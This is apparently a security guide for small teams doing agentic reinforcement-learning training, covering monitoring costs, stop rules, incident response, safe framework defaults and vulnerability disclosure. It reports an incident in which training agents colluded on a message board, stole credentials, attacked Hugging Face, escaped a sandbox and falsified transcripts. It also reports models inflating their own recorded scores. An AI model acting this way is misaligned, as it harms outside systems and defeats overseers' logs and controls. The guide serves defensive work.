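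The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly level, but the rate of more serious ones, such as those sharing data, rose sharply. A team that only counted alerts would have missed this, so teams should also sort alerts by severity.

#### Unsolved tasks drove the agents to cheat

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the set but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved. Effort may explain part of this, since agents that used more reasoning also joined the board more often.

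In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for the evaluation group METR. They explain that some tasks were impossible because nobody could exploit the specified flaw. Agents soon worked out how to produce the flags anyway, but believed the grader would also check how they had obtained them. The investigators think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, while OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on the search for solutions. The grader did not actually check how agents obtained the flags, so the attack earned no extra score and could not have shown up in a reward curve.

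About 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack. These agents were supposed to work separately, but they shared discoveries and assigned one another work. The chance that one misbehaved therefore depended heavily on what the others had done.

The outside evidence is limited. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and did not review the earlier events in training, so the account of how the behaviour arose is OpenAI's own. They also had to rely on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", for much of the reading.

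About 7 per cent of the transcripts that the three investigators evaluated contained small falsified passages showing a command other than the one that ran. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors ultimately used. Whichever account is right, a small team should record commands outside the sandbox and compare them with separate records of processes and connections.

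### What carries over to a smaller team

An eight-billion-parameter model is unlikely to find several unknown flaws and combine them, as OpenAI's agents did. OpenAI's persistent model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox so it could publish a result on GitHub, whereas even OpenAI's earlier models gave up. The example team's limits of 50 turns and 30 minutes leave less time for such a search. A package proxy that refuses uploads also removes the easiest place for agents to leave messages.

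This protection may not last. OpenAI expects open models to reach comparable abilities soon, and a team that trains its agent for persistence or cooperation is moving its own model toward those abilities.

Reward also strengthens probing in small teams' runs, and broken tasks are a danger there too. Weaker models fail more often, so a small team can have a larger share of unsolved tasks than OpenAI had. Removing such tasks before training, as Du and colleagues did, therefore makes the run safer as well as cheaper.

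In a team of three, whoever spots a strange log entry can tell everyone else in a single chat message. But nobody is on duty overnight, and the team may not have the security tool that raised OpenAI's alerts on 27 June and 19 July. Those alerts were for a network scan and unusual account activity, which a small team can watch for without reading any model's reasoning.

### What monitoring costs

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the cost of the inference it covers, though the figure varies widely between workloads. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company does not say what share of its total computing goes to this monitoring.

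OpenAI keeps the figure down by checking in stages and sending only suspicious cases on to the costlier ones. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the stages as activation probes (small detectors that read the model's internal activity at every token), a reviewing model, an investigating agent, an automated investigation and finally people. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is probably optimistic, because the company improved its monitors with knowledge of the incident.

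About half of the example team's $4,000 pays for generating rollouts, so the same 20 per cent would come to $400. Having a second model read all 204,800 rollouts could cost much more. The total would be about $2,050 if the average log has 20,000 tokens and a modest hosted model costs 50 cents per million tokens.

A cheaper plan is to check every rollout with simple rules and only a small share with the second model. The team can base the rules on the signals above and adjust them until they flag about 2 per cent of rollouts.

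| Layer | Coverage | Cost for the week | Staff time for the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and alerts | All rollouts, both machines and the cloud account | Almost nothing | 2.3 hours, for two ten-minute checks a day |
| Second model | 4,096 flagged rollouts and 10,240 chosen at random | $143 | None |
| Team members | 143 rollouts referred by the second model, and 50 chosen at random | None | 8 hours |
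| Total | | About $145 | About 10 hours |

The estimate of staff time is based on the second model referring 1 per cent of what it reads, and on a person needing three minutes for each referral and one minute for each randomly chosen rollout. If three people share the work, each spends less than three and a half hours on it. Setting up the rules may take another day or two before the first run.

Suppose half of all bad rollouts trigger a rule and the second model recognises 80 per cent of the bad rollouts it reads. If one rollout in 100,000 is bad, the plan has a 58 per cent chance of catching at least one, compared with 0.5 per cent for reading 500 rollouts at random. Without the random sample, the chance would still be 56 per cent, but the sample is worth keeping because it can find habits that nobody wrote a rule for. If such a habit spreads to one rollout in 1,000, the second model will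 read about ten cases.

The team should test the plan before relying on it. OpenAI tested its new monitor by replaying situations in which its model had misbehaved. The example team can write 20 fake logs, some with obvious attacks and some with subtle ones, mix them with ordinary logs and count how many the second model finds. The team should also give the second model no tools, since an agent's log may contain text that the model could mistake for an instruction.

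### Deciding when to stop

On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff had evidence of a network scan and let the test continue. A rule written in advance makes that decision easier. For the example team, any of these events should stop the run automatically:

- a successful connection from a sandbox to an address that is not on the allowlist
- an attempt to use a dummy credential
- a failed isolation test at the start of a rollout
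- a change to the verifier or the logs from inside a sandbox
- a Ray job, login or cloud server that nobody on the team recognises

Isolated blocked connections and odd commands can wait for the next check, unless they suddenly become frequent.

OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. By November it had also made training stop automatically when monitoring detects internet access, and could halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). For a team with nobody on duty overnight, the automatic stop matters more than a fast manual one. A false alarm that idles the node for ten hours costs $240, and the run can resume from its last checkpoint.

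### What to do after an alarm

Any of the three team members should be allowed to start the response without asking the others. The order of the response steps matters because cleaning up hastily can destroy evidence, but delay leaves the agent or intruder active.

1. Stop the job. On a Docker server, `docker pause` freezes the sandboxes with their files and memory intact. The team should do this before it ends the trainer, because many frameworks delete their sandboxes when a run ends. It should then check that nothing is still running, including copies of the model on other machines. OpenAI reported all work with the affected family of models shut down by 23 July, but found another copy in use and stopped it on 29 July.

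2. Cut the network. The team should block traffic in both directions in the cloud provider's firewall, leaving only its own way in. Rules on the machine itself are not enough, since an intruder or escaped agent may be able to change them. The block has to cover the sandbox server, the training node and the package proxy.

3. Keep the logs. The team needs copies of the rollouts, the records of processes and connections, the list of Ray jobs, the login history and the cloud account's activity log. A snapshot of each disk preserves what nobody thought to copy. All of this should go to storage that the affected machines can't change, and before the rental ends, because the provider may then erase the disks. OpenAI could connect its agents to Hugging Face only because it had kept the files that contained the stolen credentials.

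4. Change the credentials. Working from a clean laptop, the team should cancel every key that was on the affected machines or within their reach, beginning with the cloud account. Creating a new key without cancelling the old one achieves nothing. Leftover copies matter too. On 19 July, agents in a separate OpenAI test found key material that earlier agents had left on the package server and used it to become administrators again.

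5. Set the checkpoint aside. The model may have learned the behaviour, so nobody should continue training it, publish it or use it to produce data for another model. Deleting it would remove the means of repeating the event. OpenAI moved its affected checkpoints to restricted storage and also stopped models derived from them. The team should mark the last checkpoint from before the earliest sign, which may be much older than the alarm.

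6. Decide between an intruder and the agent. The evidence that would settle the ROME dispute helps here too, above all the command or program behind each suspicious event. Logins that nobody recognises point to an intruder. If the team repeats the task to test whether the agent was responsible, it should do so without a network connection. Until the answer is clear, the team should assume an intruder, because that assumption leads to the more thorough clean-up.

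A language model can help read the logs, but the team should have an open model ready. When Hugging Face tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with hosted models, their safety filters blocked the attack commands in the logs, The Record reported. The company used an open model on its own machines instead.

7. Tell the host institution and anyone affected. A university's security office or a startup's cloud provider should hear on the first day, before the team knows the cause. They can check other machines and will know whether the law sets a deadline for reporting. If traffic reached a stranger's system, its owner needs the times, the addresses involved and any exposed credentials. Hugging Face's first notice is a good model. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that it reported access to limited datasets and credentials, said that the company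 was still assessing the effects, and left the detailed timeline for 27 July. By contrast, Hugging Face learned of OpenAI's role roughly ten days after the intrusion, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

8. Fix the cause before restarting. After the incident on 5 July, OpenAI blocked the known flaw and removed the shared credential. It resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet a day later. They still had impossible tasks and a package server with other weaknesses, and the model had already learned to look for them. The team should therefore ask why the agent tried the act as well as how it succeeded.

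For the example team, the last step might mean removing a broken task, closing a network route and returning to an older checkpoint. The team should also search all earlier rollouts for the same behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR's proposals for investigating such incidents call for this kind of search. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers of the most capable models should have structured safety documentation before they continue a training run. A small team can manage with one page that records the cause, the repair and the test that confirms the repair, signed by someone on the team who did not make it.

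The second model should read every rollout from the first ten steps after the restart. There are 5,120 of them, and reading them all costs about $51. If the behaviour returns, the team has lost an afternoon of training and knows that it has not yet found the cause.

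## Setting safe defaults in the training framework

The example team has to find and change many settings to get the protections described so far. The framework's maintainers could turn most of these protections on by default. Safe defaults, which protect users who change nothing, help most in teams without security staff, because nobody there has the job of looking for unsafe settings.

### What the frameworks do today

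The scoring code in verl 0.5 (verl, 2025) sends the model's program to a separate sandbox service only if the team has entered the service's address. Otherwise, it scores the program on the training machines and prints no warning. verl's *Sandbox Fusion Example*, updated in May 2026, still describes the sandbox as something a user turns on by entering an address.

According to verl's *Sandbox Fusion Tool Integration*, the local route uses ordinary processes. Current versions also start scoring workers on every machine in the cluster, as verl's *Reward Loop* explains. A coding team that forgets to set the sandbox address may therefore run the model's programs next to the weights on all its machines. If a team writes its own scoring function, version 0.5 loads that Python file without reading the sandbox address.

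Tasks without any code carry some of the same risk. GitLab's *CVE-2026-6878* (2026) reports that verl's maths grader used `eval`, which runs text as Python code, up to version 0.7.1.

verl's *Config Explanation*, updated on 1 October 2026, lists what the framework records. By default it sends training statistics to the screen and to Weights & Biases, logs no sample answers from its validation tests and saves no regular checkpoints. It writes complete rollouts to disk only if the team names a folder. When training restarts, verl continues automatically from the newest checkpoint it finds, which after an incident could be the one the team meant to set aside. The sample configuration also lets the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, bring its own Python code from a model hub.

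rLLM records every model call automatically, which is a better default. Its introduction offers Docker, Daytona, Modal or the local machine as the sandbox, without naming the one a user gets by changing nothing. In the first example, the agent contacts the recording gateway with the word "EMPTY" in place of a key, so the gateway evidently doesn't check for a secret one.

A training framework's default sandbox can still be exposed to the network. *Replicating DeepCoder with Tinker*, a coding recipe from Thinking Machines, uses a SandboxFusion container by default. But its start command includes `-p 8080:8080`, which makes Docker open the port on all of the machine's network addresses. The command sets no key, and the SandboxFusion client in ms-enclave, another sandbox library, has no key by default either. Anyone who can reach the port can therefore probably run programs in the container.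 Using `-p 127.0.0.1:8080:8080` instead restricts access to the local machine.

The table adds the other frameworks. Most of those entries come from Griggs and Moritz, who compared ten libraries on popularity, speed and structure in September 2025 but included no column on security. A dash marks a setting missing from the descriptions.

| Framework | Where model-written code runs | Its network access | Login on control interfaces | Pickle | Saved rollouts |
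|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| verl (0.5 code, 2026 documentation) | On the training machines | The machine's own | Ray's setting | Through Ray | Only if the team names a folder |
| SkyRL (Sept. 2025) | Wherever the team's environment runs it | — | Ray's setting | Through Ray | — |
| rLLM (2026) | In one of three sandboxes or on the local machine | Depends on the choice | "EMPTY" key in the first example | Through Ray, when it trains with verl | Model calls, automatically |
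| OpenRLHF (Sept. 2025) | Wherever the team's Python function runs it | — | Ray's setting | Through Ray | — |
| TRL (Sept. 2025) | Wherever the team's reward function runs it | — | No Ray | — | — |
| ROLL (Sept. 2025) with ROCK | In ROCK's sandboxes | A separate policy for each sandbox | Ray's setting | Through Ray | — |
| verifiers (Sept. 2025), used by prime-rl | Wherever the environment runs it | — | No Ray | — | — |
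| SandboxFusion (June 2025 image) | In a Docker container | Docker's ordinary network | No key in the recipe's command | — | — |

Four of these frameworks take their login setting from Ray, along with cloudpickle, the pickle variant Ray uses for its messages. A team that chooses SGLang as its inference server gets another pickle channel. CERT/CC reported in July 2026 that this channel was still on by default while the maintainers were replacing it with msgpack. verl-omni, a related framework for models that generate images, exchanges pickled data with outside scoring servers, according to its *Reward Interface*. Whoever controls such a server could use its replies to run code on the trainer.

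Other sandbox products already ship with safer settings. Docker's *Default security posture* describes local sandboxes for coding agents that block outbound connections unless the user has written a rule for the destination, and that send name lookups through a resolver that applies the same rules. A Microsoft virtual-machine sandbox allows no internet access by default, though users can choose host files to share with it. NVIDIA's pipeline runs model-written code in a Docker container by default, but the company's *Sandbox for code execution* warns that this container is not fully secure and recommends a virtual machine. A training framework could start from any of these defaults.

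### What happened when maintainers changed a default

Most of these frameworks use PyTorch for training, and before version 2.6 its `torch.load` function used pickle without restrictions. The maintainers added warnings in version 2.4 and made `weights_only=True` the default in version 2.6, which loads weights and refuses most other objects. PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change* cites a ByteDance intern's attack on large computing clusters as a recent example of the danger. In the release notes, the maintainers describe the change as an important security improvement that breaks compatibility with older code.

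After PyTorch 2.6 stopped using `weights_only=False` by default, contributors to some projects proposed setting it explicitly. vviitani-amd, a developer on GitHub, proposed adding it to fairseq, an older research toolkit, to keep it working as before. zhengruifeng (2025) proposed the same for a file in Apache Spark, a system for processing large amounts of data. A reviewer asked whether the setting was necessary and quoted PyTorch's rule against using it on untrusted files. zhengruifeng answered that it had been the default before version 2.6.

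Training software contains the same exception. SGLang still used it for some model files in July 2026. verl's checkpoint-merging script also used it in versions before 0.4.0, according to Snyk's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data Affecting verl package* (2025). By contrast, the developers of onnxruntime, which runs trained models, rewrote two scripts in 2026 to request the safe mode even on older versions of PyTorch, according to a change displayed by SemanticDiff.

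Nobody can tell from a handful of cases how many projects opted out. But the new default helps even when they do. Before version 2.6, a dangerous call looked like any other:

```python
torch.load(path)
```

The dangerous version now has to include `weights_only=False`, which a reviewer can question and a text search can find. Spark's reviewer noticed the problem because the author had to write that argument explicitly.

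PyTorch was stricter with `torch.hub`, a function that downloads models together with their code. It used to run code from an unknown repository after only a warning. From version 2.11 it requires the user's approval first, and the maintainers removed the warning-only option, according to PyTorch's *pypi torch 2.11.0*.

Ray's maintainers introduced their login in stages. Saglam announced it in November 2025, writing "Secure-by-default is coming to Ray". But the login was off by default, which VulnCheck treated as a flaw in itself and scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity. Nine months later, Saglam still described the login as opt-in. The documentation for later versions describes two further steps.

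| Ray version | Script that starts Ray on one machine | `ray start --head` when no token exists | Additional machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.52 | No login | Starts without a login | No login |
| 2.59 | Creates a token and requires it | Starts without a login and logs a warning | No login unless the team sets it |
| 2.61 | Creates a token and requires it | Refuses to start | Login required |

The intermediate step created a new problem in version 2.59, where an additional node ignores an available token unless the team also sets `RAY_AUTH_MODE=token`. Without that setting, the node can't join a protected cluster, even when both run on the same computer, according to Ray.

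Ray 2.61 makes token login easier to set up. Its command for launching a cluster, `ray up`, creates a token and copies it to every machine, but a team that starts its machines by hand still has to copy the file. Tools that collect Ray's performance data also need the token. When two machines have different login settings, Ray refuses the connection instead of falling back to an open one. A team can turn the login off, but only by doing so on every machine and client. Ray then logs a warning that anyone who can reach the cluster's ports can run code on it.

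However, Ray's new default gives little protection from an agent whose code runs on the host. According to Ray, everything that runs as the same user on a machine reads the token from one file, `~/.ray/auth_token`. If verl scores programs locally under that user account, the model's programs can also read the token and submit jobs with it. A team needs both the login and the sandbox as defaults, because neither alone gives much protection against the agent.

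It is too early to measure how Ray's change affects the number of exposed servers, but MongoDB, a widely used database, changed its defaults earlier. Its early versions accepted connections from any address and needed no password. The official Linux packages began listening only on the local machine with version 2.6 in 2014, and version 3.6 extended this to all installations in late 2017. John Matherly, founder of the search engine Shodan, counted about 30,000 open MongoDB servers in July 2015 and about 35,000 that December. In July 2020 the news site ZDNet reported that an attacker had left ransom notes on 22,900 databases without passwords, roughly 47 per cent of all MongoDB databases reachable from the internet.

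These counts used different methods, and far more people were using MongoDB in 2020, so the share of open servers may have fallen a good deal, but the number stayed in the tens of thousands. A new default does not change an old installation or a configuration file copied from an old tutorial, and it can't stop a user from opening the port on purpose.

### A proposed set of defaults

The file below shows how a framework could present eight safe defaults. The setting names are invented, and the limits fit the example team's run.

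```yaml
run_model_code: in_sandbox       # or: on_this_machine_without_isolation
outbound_traffic: blocked        # or: addresses and ports for one task
listen_on: 127.0.0.1             # with a generated token
network_messages: msgpack        # no pickle
limits: {hours: 200, rollouts: 250000, extra_machines: 0}
rollout_log: ./rollouts          # written outside the sandbox
startup_check: required
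on_alarm: pause
```

Each default costs something, and a determined user can defeat every one of them.

| Default | Cost in speed or convenience | How a user would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Model code runs only in a sandbox | Setting up the sandbox before the first coding run | Choose the override, or run the code from another script |
| Outbound traffic blocked | Tasks that download packages fail until the team lists a source | Allow every address |
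| Local interfaces with a token | A tunnel to view the dashboard, and a file to copy to each machine | Listen on 0.0.0.0 and disable the login, or publish the token by mistake |
| No pickle from the network | Developers have to convert special Python objects | Hide a pickle in a text field and load it at the other end |
| Resource and spending limits | A run can stop just before it would have finished | Set the limits absurdly high |
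| Full rollout logs | About 16 GB for the example team, possibly including secrets | Turn the log off or delete it |
| Start-up check that fails closed | Some seconds per run, and a faulty check blocks a safe run | Edit the check so that it always passes |
| Alarm that pauses the run | $24 for each hour the node is idle, plus storage for checkpoints | Write a script that resumes automatically |

#### Running the code in a sealed sandbox

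The framework should refuse to execute the model's code if no sandbox responds. In verl 0.5, the change could begin with two lines at the point where the program looks for the sandbox's address:

```python
if not sandbox_url and not config.run_on_this_machine_without_isolation:
    raise RuntimeError("No sandbox is configured for model-written code.")
```

The override's name is deliberately long so that someone who reads it in a colleague's configuration will understand the danger, which a short name like `fast_reward: true` would not convey. The framework should also record the override in the log of every run that uses it.

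These lines are not enough for a team's own scoring function, because the framework can't detect whether that function executes the model's program. The framework should therefore run the whole function in a sandbox without keys or a network connection. The function needs only the rollout and the tests from the trainer, and it returns a number.

A sandbox does not have to slow training down. verl's maintainers estimate that a remote sandbox service with more processors can shorten the scoring stage by 10 to 30 per cent, depending on the quality of the generated code. The gain comes from moving work to additional machines, so a team that runs its sandbox on the training node should not expect the same improvement.

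To block outbound traffic, the framework would start each sandbox without network access and connect it only to the addresses listed in its task. Exceptions should be set per task. If one task in 1,000 needs a package source, a run-wide setting would also open that connection for the other 999.

#### Protecting interfaces and messages

Every server that the framework starts should listen on 127.0.0.1 and create its own token on first use. When a run uses several machines, the framework can make the servers listen on the machines' private addresses instead and distribute the token itself, as `ray up` does.

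Ray uses one secret for everything, but a training framework should use a separate token for each service, so that a sandbox with permission to request text from the model can't also submit jobs or load weights. It should store the tokens in files that only the trainer can read, not in environment variables, which programs started by the trainer normally inherit. KubeRay, which runs Ray on Kubernetes, puts the token into an environment variable in each container, according to the Ray project. Model-written code running directly in such a container could read it.

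Pickle is easiest to drop where messages are simple. A scoring server receives a task and an answer and returns a number, and verl-omni's servers return only a list of numbers. JSON can carry all of this, but it has to encode images as text, which makes them about a third larger. Msgpack carries images unchanged. The receiving program should also check each message against a fixed list of fields and reject any message that doesn't match. Replacing pickle inside Ray would require rebuilding Ray, so Ray's messages have to stay behind the login and on a private network.

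#### Limiting and recording the run

verl 0.5 already has limits for its sandbox service, with 1,024 MB of memory for each program and 64 programs at a time. But it passes them on only when the team has entered the service's address, so a team that runs the code locally loses these limits along with the isolation. A safer framework would have no route that skips them.

The whole run needs a time limit too. The example team plans to use its node for about 168 hours. A 200-hour limit would cap the GPU cost of a forgotten or stuck run at $4,800. At the limit, the framework should save a checkpoint, stop the sandboxes and release any machines it has rented. The framework cannot limit what an intruder spends with a stolen cloud key, so the team also needs a budget alert from its provider.

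The trainer should log each command, its output, the score and the reason the rollout ended, and it must store these logs outside the sandbox. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three models in training together, in which two raised their own recorded accuracy and the strongest lowered a competitor's. The models needed only write access to the results files to do this.

Reading saved rollouts also reveals faults that averages don't show. In a sample rollout from verl's documentation, the task is to calculate a man's total pay when he earns $200,000 plus a 10 per cent bonus. The model correctly answers 220000.0 but scores 0, probably because the verifier compared the answer with "220000" as text. On a training curve, this would look the same as a wrong answer.

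The example team's 204,800 rollouts, at 20,000 tokens each, come to about 16 GB of text, which is easy to store. Privacy is the greater concern, because an agent may print a key or a confidential file. By default, the framework should therefore keep the full log on the team's own storage and send only the statistics to a hosted service.

#### Checking the start and pausing on an alarm

The framework should run the isolation tests itself and begin training only if every test finishes and passes. Similarly, `ray start --head` in Ray 2.61 stops if there is no token and shows an error with the command for creating one. Ray 2.59 only logs a warning and starts anyway, so a team that starts a run on a Friday evening may not see the warning until Monday.

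Arctic-SWE's start-up check lacks an outside address. To add one, the maintainers would have to run a small public test server or ask each team to supply an address. Asking teams adds a question to the set-up, but it doesn't make every user's training depend on the maintainers' server.

When an alarm goes off, the framework should freeze the sandboxes, stop new rollouts and alert a person. This pause must not count towards a rollout's time limit, or the frozen rollouts would time out with a reward of 0 and the model would train on incorrect rewards. The framework should also save the current weights in a separate folder and require someone to name a checkpoint before training resumes. With verl's current settings, a restart would load the newest checkpoint.

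A team can name an older checkpoint only if the framework has been saving checkpoints. For an eight-billion-parameter model, the weights and optimizer data take about 100 GB at full precision, so saving them every 50 steps would use about 800 GB over the example team's run. That storage requirement may explain why regular saving is off by default in verl, but without regular saving the team could return only to the original model.

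### Objections to safer defaults

The most practical objection to safe defaults is that people who want to see a first result will switch off whatever stands in the way, as the fairseq and Spark developers proposed to do. Some may copy the framework and delete the check. That is worse than overriding the default, because the copy has no named setting to search for and misses later fixes, as happened with the pickle code that spread between inference servers.

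Maintainers can keep setup simple by requiring protection only where a task needs it. A maths task whose verifier compares two numbers can run without a sandbox, so the usual first example would still start with one command. For coding tasks, the installation can include a sandbox that works without extra setup. Overrides should be as narrow as possible, since a user who can allow one address has less reason to open the whole network. They should also apply to a single run and be set on the command line, because people copy configuration files from one another and would copy any saved override too.

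Ray's maintainers have long argued that the platform should provide isolation, and they still describe the token as an additional measure. Some platforms provide strong isolation. Red Hat reports that OpenShift AI automatically isolates the network of every Ray cluster created on it and sets up certificates that the machines use to identify one another. Network rules set by the platform are stronger than anything a framework can enforce with its user's own permissions, because a program that takes over the user's account can't undo them.

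The example team has no such platform. It rents a bare server and has no administrator to add the missing rules. Only the framework tracks which processes run the model's code, so it can also start those processes without network access while leaving the trainer connected. A team on a well-run platform can use both approaches. The start-up check would pass, giving the team independent evidence that the platform's rules cover its sandboxes.

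Others worry that defaults give false assurance. PyTorch's safe loading mode was itself flawed before version 2.10.0. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-24747*, a specially made checkpoint could corrupt memory despite `weights_only=True` and might then run code. Debian's current stable release still contained the vulnerable version 2.6.0, the first to use safe loading by default.

A flawed protection is still better than none in this case. Ordinary pickle runs commands by design, so an attacker doesn't need to find a flaw, and an update can't fix this behavior. But the objection is a good reason to describe defaults modestly, as NVIDIA does with its sandbox. At the start of each run, a framework could print what it tested and what it did not, for example that the network block works and that the container shares the host's kernel. This would be much more informative for the team than "Secure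 mode: on".

The last objection is that maintainers may not have time for this work. They are often small teams themselves, and some already have trouble keeping up with security reports. The reporter of the flaw in verl's maths grader received no reply, and CERT/CC could not coordinate with SGLang's maintainers. By May 2026, verl's maintainers had removed their ready-made tool for running an agent's code in SandboxFusion, so users had to write their own from a description. Eight new features would be a lot of work for such a project, and each would bring questions from users whose runs no longer start.

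Not all eight are new. verl already contains the sandbox connection and the code that saves rollouts, so its maintainers mainly need to change the default settings. Listening on the local address is also a small change. Maintainers of the four frameworks that use Ray can add the login by requiring version 2.61 and relying on Ray's developers for the rest. They don't need to write their own network block either, as Docker's sandboxes show. The pause and the spending limits take real development time and can come later. ByteDance, Alibaba and Hugging Face, which started or maintain verl, ROLL and TRL, can afford that time much more easily than a university group can afford a security specialist.

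## Documenting risks and handling reported flaws

Safe defaults still leave some work to the user. For example, Ray's login does not help a team that runs its agent's code under the same account as Ray. Such a team depends on documentation that describes the remaining risks and on maintainers who respond when someone reports a new one.

### One page on what the framework protects

Ray's maintainers publish a good short statement of this kind. They write that "Security and isolation must be enforced outside of the Ray Cluster" and that Ray treats "a tuning experiment, a rootkit install, or an S3 bucket inspection" alike. vLLM's maintainers are as direct in their security guide, where they call all traffic between machines "insecure by default" and tell users to put the machines on an isolated network.

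Both pages assume that the reader has colleagues. Ray's maintainers make developers responsible for running only trusted code and "platform providers" responsible for the network. The example team rents a bare server, so its three members have both jobs. They also can't follow the rule about trusted code, because their model writes the code. A training framework therefore needs its own page, and its maintainers can write one before they change any defaults. For verl as it now works, the page could look like this:

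| Risk | What the framework does | What you have to do |
|---|---|---|
| The model's code reads keys or weights | Nothing, unless you enter a sandbox address | Run a sandbox on a separate machine |
| The model's code reaches the internet | Nothing | Block outbound traffic and test the block |
| A stranger submits a job | Relies on Ray's login | Use Ray 2.61 or later and close the ports |
| The agent cheats on its tasks | Nothing | Hide the answers and read rollouts |
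| A run restarts after an incident | Loads the newest checkpoint | Name an older one yourself |

Such a page should describe what happens if a user changes nothing, because labels like "opt-out" are easy to get wrong. When Saglam announced Ray's login in November 2025, he wrote that it would "ship as an opt-out", which normally means a feature is on until someone disables it. The login was actually opt-in, as he later wrote, so someone who trusted the first description could have left a dashboard open for months. A sentence such as "If you do nothing, anyone who can reach this port can run programs" avoids the problem.

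Many users will never open that page, so the warning also has to appear next to the setting. In verl's configuration, one comment would do:

```yaml
sandbox_fusion:
  url: null   # If empty, programs written by the model run on the training machines.
```

### Why example scripts matter

Most people start from a working example and change as little as possible, so an unsafe line in an example ends up in many projects. OpenAI's researchers anticipated this in *human-eval*, a program that tests models on short coding problems. They commented out the line that runs the model's code so that nobody could run the code before finding the warning beside that line.

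The precaution was lost when the code was copied. In an adapted version on Imperial College London's website, the comment still tells readers to take precautions before activating the next line, but that line is already active. In another copy, on Hugging Face, a function that disables some destructive commands carries the warning that it "is NOT a security sandbox", but someone who only calls the function from another program won't see this. Two copies don't show how common the problem is, but they show that a warning can remain in the code after its safeguard has been removed.

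Helper scripts need the same care as the main library. The unsafe checkpoint loading that INCIBE recorded in verl was in a separate script for merging files. Old examples are also a risk. After removing their SandboxFusion tool, verl's maintainers left the guide online and referred readers to an earlier version of the project for the code. A team that copies that code will not get later fixes.

Safe examples for agentic training exist, mostly from infrastructure projects. Agent Sandbox, a project for running isolated code on Kubernetes, has an example that keeps the Ray process managing a rollout in the trusted cluster and sends the model's code to a sandbox elsewhere. The tutorial in Google's *High-Performance Distributed RL on GKE Standard* uses the same design with gVisor containers that are already running, so a worker gets one in under 200 milliseconds. Both need a Kubernetes cluster,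 which the example team doesn't have.

Ray now also has a gVisor sandbox library, which needs less infrastructure. But it runs the sandboxes on Ray's own worker machines, and Ray's maintainers warn that the interface "can change or disappear in any release".

An example for one Docker server is missing. It should start a sandbox with no network connection, no keys and fixed limits, then train a tiny model for a few steps. It should also include a test program that tries to read a fake key and contact an outside address, and show both attempts failing. Users who copy the example would then also copy the test.

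### A checklist before the first run

Guides for small teams can leave out security. Verma's book has 163 chapters, including a template for analysing failed runs, but none of the chapter titles mentions security or sandboxing.

A framework could ship a checklist that asks for results, since "firewall configured" is easy to tick without looking.

| Check | Result to record |
|---|---|
| Scan the node from a phone | No port answers |
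| Submit a Ray job without a token | Error 401 |
| Search the sandbox for a fake key | Nothing found |
| Contact an outside server from the sandbox | Fails with the block on, works with it off |
| Score an empty and a reference solution | 0 and 1 |
| Look for later versions of the repository | None found |
| Run one harmless command as the agent | It appears in the log outside the sandbox |
| Trigger a test alarm | The run pauses and a phone rings |
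| Name the people in charge | One for each night, plus a contact at the host institution |

Someone other than the person who set up the run should fill it in. The framework could save the answers with the run's configuration, so that anyone investigating later knows which protections were working when the run started.

### Taking in a report and publishing the fix

Anyone who finds a flaw needs a private way to report it, because a public post also informs attackers. GitHub offers a form for this. vLLM's *Vulnerability Management* describes how a named team then assesses the report, works with the reporter and the maintainers on a fix, and publishes an advisory.

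According to vLLM's *Security Policy*, the maintainers repair the most serious flaws in a private copy of the code and lesser ones in public. They may warn selected organisations, usually a few days before the release. An organisation qualifies if it has a large internal deployment, an established security team or a record of regular contributions. The example team has none of these, so it will hear about a serious flaw at the same time as attackers. It should subscribe to the project's advisories and read them the day they are published.

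The vLLM policy sets no deadline for a first reply. The *Security Policy* of ca-biositing, a much smaller project outside AI, promises to acknowledge a report within one week and assess it within two. The project supports only the latest release. That is realistic for volunteers, but a training team may be in the middle of a run and unable to change versions, so a framework's maintainers should also fix flaws in the previous release. NVIDIA's RAPIDS libraries offer three private ways to report a flaw, including encrypted email to a company security team. A small project can manage with one if at least two people receive the messages.

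A policy for a small framework fits in a few lines:

```text
Report flaws through GitHub's private form, never in a public issue.
Write URGENT if attackers are already using the flaw.
Two maintainers receive every report. We answer urgent ones within
a day and others within 7 days, with an assessment by day 21.
We repair the newest release and the one before it.
Example and helper scripts are included.
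We publish an advisory for every confirmed flaw, even if we will not fix it.
If you hear nothing for 14 days, contact CERT/CC.
```

The last line gives the reporter somewhere to go if both maintainers are away or have left the project.

### How four projects have responded

The documented cases differ widely. They are only the ones that became public, so they don't measure how each project treats an average report.

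| Project | Case | What the maintainers did |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM | Pickle flaw in an older engine | Published an advisory explaining why they would not fix it |
| Ray | Attack through the browser | Received a private report and published the fix and advisory together |
| Ray | Missing login | Disputed the flaw, then added a login two years later |
| SGLang | Several groups of flaws in 2026 | Did not answer CERT/CC, but repaired some of them |
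| verl | Unsafe maths grader | Did not answer the reporter |

#### SGLang and CERT/CC

SGLang's maintainers left reports of security flaws unanswered for months. Orca Security reported three flaws through CERT/CC and had received no response from the maintainers by the time it published them. CERT/CC also got no response about CVE-2026-5760, a flaw in another part of the program. It notified the project of the three flaws in its *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) on 2 April and published on 18 May, 46 days later, without a reply. Two more attempts to reach the project failed in July.

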